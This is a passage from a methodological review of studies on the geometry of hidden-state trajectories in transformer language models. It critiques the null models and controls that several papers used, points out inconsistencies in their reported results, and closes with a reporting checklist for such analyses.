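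Lubana and colleagues also found that up to 80% of the variance of a state lay in the directions spanned by the 500 states before it. For independent noise spread equally over 4,096 dimensions, the figure would be about 12%, but it would be much higher if the noise were concentrated in a few directions. Measuring how much of the 80% is due to memory therefore requires a comparison with noise that has the same covariance as the states.

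Scrambled text must be run through the model again, and how much it is scrambled determines which claim it tests. Shuffling all the words removes both syntax and topic, while shuffling whole sentences keeps the syntax within each one. *A Zipf-preserving, long-range correlated surrogate for written language and other symbolic sequences* (2026) describes a version that keeps word frequencies and long-range correlations but loses syntax. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) uses embedded words to examine how texts return to a meaning in bursts separated by long gaps. It tests two null models in turn, a random permutation of the embedded words and a sequence with matched long-range memory. Neither reproduced the bursts, so vocabulary and general memory can't explain them.

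An untrained model has neither the skills nor the side effects of training, such as massive activations and rogue dimensions. If a pattern appears in the trained model but not in the untrained one, either the skills or the side effects could have produced it.

All five null models also remove or damage ordinary language. A claim about reasoning therefore needs a sixth comparison, with fluent text of the same length and format that contains no reasoning. For a numbered proof, this text could be a description of a kitchen set out in numbered steps.

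### A thousand random polylines

Di Sipio and colleagues took one noun or verb from each of 100 sentences and followed its hidden state through the layers. For comparison, they built 1,000 polylines with the same step lengths but random directions. They counted the flat angles (below 80°) and sharp angles (above 100°) between steps. In the large BERT model, 633 of 2,300 angles were flat or sharp, while almost none of the polylines' angles were. The model's path was 10.07 times as long as the straight line between its ends, compared with 4.72 times for the polylines.

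The paper states that this control accounts for anisotropy, but directions drawn uniformly at random have no anisotropy. In 768 dimensions, the angle between two such directions averages 90°, and 80° is 4.8 standard deviations below that, so the null count is practically zero for any model of that width. The other null values are also close to the textbook ones. For 12 steps in the base-size BERT, the paper's random polylines have a length ratio of 3.42, and the random-walk formula gives $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.46$.

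Steps with uneven variance would be a harder test. If the steps had a participation ratio of 40, about 27% of the angles between independent steps would be flat or sharp, nearly the same as the 28% in the large BERT. Uneven variance can't be the whole explanation, because it would produce as many sharp angles as flat ones, and the model had 527 flat and 106 sharp. Fixed vectors that each block adds to every word could account for the imbalance.

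Such fixed vectors would also weaken the statistics. In DistilRoBERTa, each of the 100 words has five turning angles, and 193 of the 500 angles were flat. That number would result if nearly every word had flat angles at the same two turns. The words would then all reflect the same property of the layers, but the paper's paired tests assume they are independent evidence.

Di Sipio and colleagues write that all their p-values are below 0.005, but their results include a p-value of 1.00. It is for the small DeBERTaV3 model in the first experiment, where the length ratio was 0.10 lower than in the polylines.

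### A shuffled path that kept its effect

In *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Li (2025) related text quality to three properties of final-layer token paths: average step length, the silhouette score of clusters, and topological persistence. Topological persistence measures how long groups and loops last as the analyst links points at increasing distances. They ran three controls and published the coefficients, so readers can check their conclusion.

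According to their appendix, the coefficient that links step length to perplexity falls to near zero and loses significance under all three controls. The table in the same appendix disagrees:

| Condition | Coefficient for log perplexity | Significant |
|---|---|---|
| Original paths | −0.9589 | Yes ($p<0.001$) |
| States in random order | −0.5526 | Yes ($p<0.001$) |
| States replaced by Gaussian noise | −9.3779 | No |
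| Quality scores assigned to the wrong paths | −0.0162 | No |

Only the last row fits the description. The sign also conflicts with the paper's main results, which give +0.015 for the same relation, and with the theory, which predicts a positive value.

The sizes of the coefficients are hard to compare because each is a change in log perplexity per unit of step length, and shuffling changes the typical step. In Gaussian noise the average step is almost the same in every run, which explains why the coefficient is huge but uncertain. The coefficient for shuffled states is significant, even though the average step after shuffling measures only how widely the states are spread. Spread alone therefore predicts perplexity, so showing that the effect comes from order requires comparing how much variance each version explains.

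Zhang and colleagues also report a significantly higher silhouette score for the original paths than for the shuffled ones. Reordering points can't change their clusters, apart from small differences due to the clustering algorithm's random start. Shuffling each dimension separately could produce such a result, but it would destroy the covariance as well as the order.

Gaussian noise should predict nothing about a text, but three significant associations remain in the table for this control, two of them for persistence. The paper reports that none remained. Differences in length are a likely cause of these associations, because persistence is a sum that grows with the number of points, and some answers may have ended early.

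### Why three plotting methods can agree and mislead

In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) averaged the states of all the tokens in a prompt and followed this average through the layers of three small models. The average turning angle was 41° to 48° for reasoning prompts and 15° to 18° for simple rewordings. Prompts on the same subject also moved closer together in the later layers.

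In one of the paper's four controls, the researchers assigned subjects to prompts at random. The index of convergence then peaked at 0.02 to 0.03 instead of 0.41 to 0.58, so the groups do differ, though the difference could be in meaning or in wording. Shuffling the layers removed the upward trend, but it would remove any trend. In untrained models the differences in turning angle fell below 3°, which rules out architecture as the only cause.

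But comparing with untrained models can't rule out an effect of massive activations, because these arise in training. The average over a prompt includes the first token, whose extreme values are divided by 5 in a 5-token prompt and by 15 in a 15-token prompt. Differences in prompt length could therefore change the angles only in trained models. Repeating the measurement without the first token would show whether they do.

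The fourth control is agreement among PCA, UMAP and t-SNE, which Pandey and colleagues take as ruling out structure created by the projection. All three methods start from the same vectors, so one rogue dimension can make them agree. In the stretched cloud from the table of diagnostics, one dimension switches between 180 and −180 and the other 767 are ordinary. Two states lie about 30 apart if they have the same sign in that dimension, and about 361 apart if they have opposite signs. PCA makes the rogue dimension its first component, and UMAP and t-SNE find all of a state's near neighbours on its own side. All three plots show two clean clusters, for any random seed.

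After standardization, the two distances are 39.17 and 39.22, and the clusters disappear from all three plots. Agreement among methods shows that the pattern doesn't depend on the plotting algorithm. To find out whether it depends on a few dimensions or tokens, the analyst has to change the input data.

Pandey and colleagues did not keep the two methods separate in this study, because they fitted UMAP to the output of a 50-component PCA. They had fitted that PCA to the input embeddings alone, and UMAP could not recover anything it discarded. This problem affects only the plots, since they calculated all their measurements in the full space. In the figure for their result on ambiguous words, the caption attributes the main ratio to "mock data", which they would have to clarify before anyone relies on the figure.

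### Three claims about token paths

Three groups make larger claims about token paths. Jaca and colleagues find signs of chaos. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, find that the paths collapse onto low-dimensional surfaces. Zhou and colleagues describe reasoning as a smooth flow that logic steers.

| | Jaca and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
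|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Greedy answers from one 1.5-billion-parameter model | Sampled answers of up to 15,000 tokens from four model families | Arguments written by GPT-5 and read by six models |
| Points on the path | Newest token, mainly at the final layer | Newest token, summarized at the final layer | Average over the tokens of each reasoning step, final layer |
| Normalization | None; cosine distance with windows of 16 tokens | Each answer's own mean subtracted | None |
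| Main controls | Random vectors, restricted attention, a separate sentence encoder | Shuffled order, weakly structured prompts, shortened answers | Reasoning steps in random order |

### Chaos measured by cosine distance

Jaca and colleagues treat bounded motion as one sign of chaos, but cosine distance can never exceed 2, so every path meets this condition. The other sign is the jump in distance when two runs first choose different words. The paper lacks a null model for this jump, in which no small disturbance grows. An analyst could build one by taking an undisturbed run, forcing the second most likely token at some point and letting the model continue. If the distance jumps by the same amount, the jump measures the effect of one changed word.

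Counting the tokens before the runs choose different words is a stronger measurement, because it doesn't depend on any distance between hidden states. The researchers used it in their best control, which limited how far back the model could attend. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never diverged. With very short spans, they diverged almost immediately. With intermediate spans, they often never diverged, because the disturbed prompt moved outside the span before it had changed a word. With long spans, they diverged again, but later.

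This is good evidence that attention carries the disturbance forward. It is weaker evidence about normal operation, because a short span also cuts off the first token, which usually serves as the attention sink. Without it, the model may write abnormal text. A delayed change of word also does not amount to exponential growth.

The paper also estimates a correlation dimension by counting the pairs of points within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other and finding the power of $\varepsilon$ at which this count grows. Final-layer paths scaled differently from random vectors, which Jaca and colleagues read as a sign of low-dimensional chaos, though they don't treat the estimate as precise. Random vectors are the wrong comparison for a path whose neighbouring points are alike. Distances in a random walk grow with the square root of the number of steps, so the number of pairs within $\varepsilon$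 grows as $\varepsilon^2$ and the correlation dimension is 2, even though the walk has no structure.

Repetition could also explain the scaling. Small models often repeat themselves under greedy decoding, and repeated passages produce points that are close together. The scaling broke down when the researchers sampled words at random, which is equally consistent with repetition and chaos. The missing checks are excluding pairs of nearby or identical tokens and comparing the remaining pairs with autoregressive noise.

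### Collapse onto a low-dimensional surface

Ma and colleagues estimate dimension from the distances between each state and its 20 nearest neighbours, and often find fewer than ten dimensions. A simpler estimator of the same family shows what noise would give. If $r_j$ is the distance to the $j$-th neighbour, the estimate is

$$\hat d = \left(\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20}\log\frac{r_{20}}{r_j}\right)^{-1}$$

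On a smooth path, the nearest neighbours are the ten tokens before and the ten after. In the limit of very many dimensions, the estimate is then about 2.5 for a random walk, 3.4 for autoregressive noise with a correlation of 0.9, and 41 for the same noise with a correlation of 0.3. Correlation between neighbouring tokens could explain the low values if it is strong at the final layer, but not if it is as weak as the turning angles in GPT-2 XL imply. If it is that weak, the next candidates are repeated words and a few dominant dimensions, and subtracting the mean of each answer does not correct for either.

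The paper contrasts its low dimension estimates with the dimension of the vocabulary vectors, which it estimates to be close to the model's full width. This compares one answer, full of related and repeated words, with a list of distinct tokens. An equal number of states from many unrelated texts would be a fairer reference. The contrast may also depend on the estimator, since Jaca and colleagues found that their model's vocabulary vectors had a much lower dimension than random vectors.

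Ma and colleagues ran three controls and report, without giving numbers, that the controls did not reproduce the compact surfaces. One replaced the questions with weakly structured prompts, which is the right kind of test for a claim about reasoning. The reported result is puzzling for the other two. Shuffling the saved states can't change the estimate, because nearest-neighbour distances don't depend on order. The estimate would change only if the researchers had scrambled the text and run the model again. The third control shortened the answers to show that long answers were not responsible for the surfaces. But if the surfaces failed to appear in the shorter answers, length would be a likely cause.

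The paper's second measure, information volume, has the same insensitivity to order:

$$V = \tfrac12\log\det\!\left(I + \frac{d}{T}ZZ^\top\right)$$

Here $d$ is the width of the model, $T$ the number of tokens and $Z$ the matrix of centred states. The measure depends heavily on scale and size. For independent noise with a variance of 1 in every dimension, it takes these values:

| Width | Tokens | Information volume |
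|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 500 | 2,200 |
| 2,048, all states multiplied by 10 | 500 | 3,400 |
| 8,192 | 500 | 2,900 |
| 8,192 | 1,000 | 5,500 |

Ma and colleagues report that information volume rises with depth and conclude that later layers amplify relevant distinctions. Any growth in the spread of the states would also raise the volume. They also combine this volume with the two dimension estimates into a score whose rank correlation with benchmark results exceeds 0.9. Larger models are wider and usually do better on benchmarks, so the score may largely track model size. Ma and colleagues need to compare the score with a ranking by parameter count, and to calculate the volume on answers cut to equal length and scaled to equal variance.

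### Smooth flows of reasoning

Zhou and colleagues have the strongest design of the three. They took 30 logical structures of 8 to 16 steps and had GPT-5 write each one out on 20 topics in four languages. Two arguments with the same logic can therefore share almost no words. The researchers then compared positions, steps (which they call velocity) and Menger curvature. The values for Qwen3 0.6B were:

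| Arguments share | Position | Step direction | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Logic, with reasoning steps shuffled | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Texts that shared the same logic had more similar steps and curvature in all six models. This similarity remained when the topic and language changed, so vocabulary can't explain it. The researchers also scrambled the text and ran the model again, which is a stricter control than reordering saved states.

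It is unclear whether the similarity comes from the logic of the argument or from its layout. Versions of one argument also share a pattern of sentence types and lengths, such as a long premise followed by a short conclusion. Sentence length affects the path because an average over fewer tokens is noisier. If token states are independent, steps between averages of 5 tokens are 41% longer than steps between averages of 10, and at equal angles their Menger curvature is 29% lower. A shared pattern of sentence lengths could therefore be enough to make the curvatures correlate.

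Shuffling each argument separately destroys this shared pattern along with the logic. A better null model would apply the same random order to all versions of an argument. Sentence types and lengths would still match across versions, but the deduction would no longer work. If the similarity persisted, the layout would be enough to explain the similarity.

The claim that trajectories are smooth has less support. Zhou and colleagues assume smoothness and acknowledge that discrete text can't establish it, since a smooth curve can pass through any list of points. As an illustration, they plot the step lengths for six answers to one mathematics problem and see no abrupt jumps. Independent random states wouldn't show abrupt jumps either, because they are all nearly the same distance apart. A test of smoothness has to compare the directions of steps with those in autoregressive noise.

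### Reporting checklist

1. **Recording.** Give the model, numerical precision, decoding settings and layer, and say whether the states come before or after normalization.
2. **Path.** Say whether it runs over tokens or layers. Give the first and last point, the sampling interval and any averaging.
3. **Texts.** Give their number, source, format and range of lengths, including the chat template.
4. **Extreme tokens.** State the rule for flagging them, chosen in advance. Report how many there were in each group and where, and give every result with and without them.
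5. **Dominant dimensions.** For each layer, report the mean-norm ratio and the largest shares of cosine similarity, variance and squared step length.
6. **Normalization.** Give the formula, the reason for choosing it and the texts used to fit it. Show the main result under one alternative.
7. **Measures.** Write out each formula, and give the value expected from independent states and from a random walk of the same length.
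8. **Length.** Explain how the analysis handles answers of different lengths, and repeat it on windows of equal length.
9. **Plots.** Give the variance and squared step length that a PCA plot keeps, or the settings and random seeds of a t-SNE or UMAP plot. Name the data used to fit the axes.
10. **Claim.** State in one sentence which property of the path the result is meant to show.
11. **Null models.** Choose at least one that lacks this property and keeps as much else as possible. Confirm that shuffling can change the measure at all. Put artificial paths through every earlier step.
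12. **Results.** Print the real and artificial values side by side, with the number of artificial paths. Count texts, not tokens or layers, as independent cases.
13. **Comparison text.** For a claim about reasoning, include fluent text of the same length and layout that contains none.
14. **New data.** Repeat the main result on texts that played no part in choosing the layer, the normalization or the measure, and report the controls that failed.
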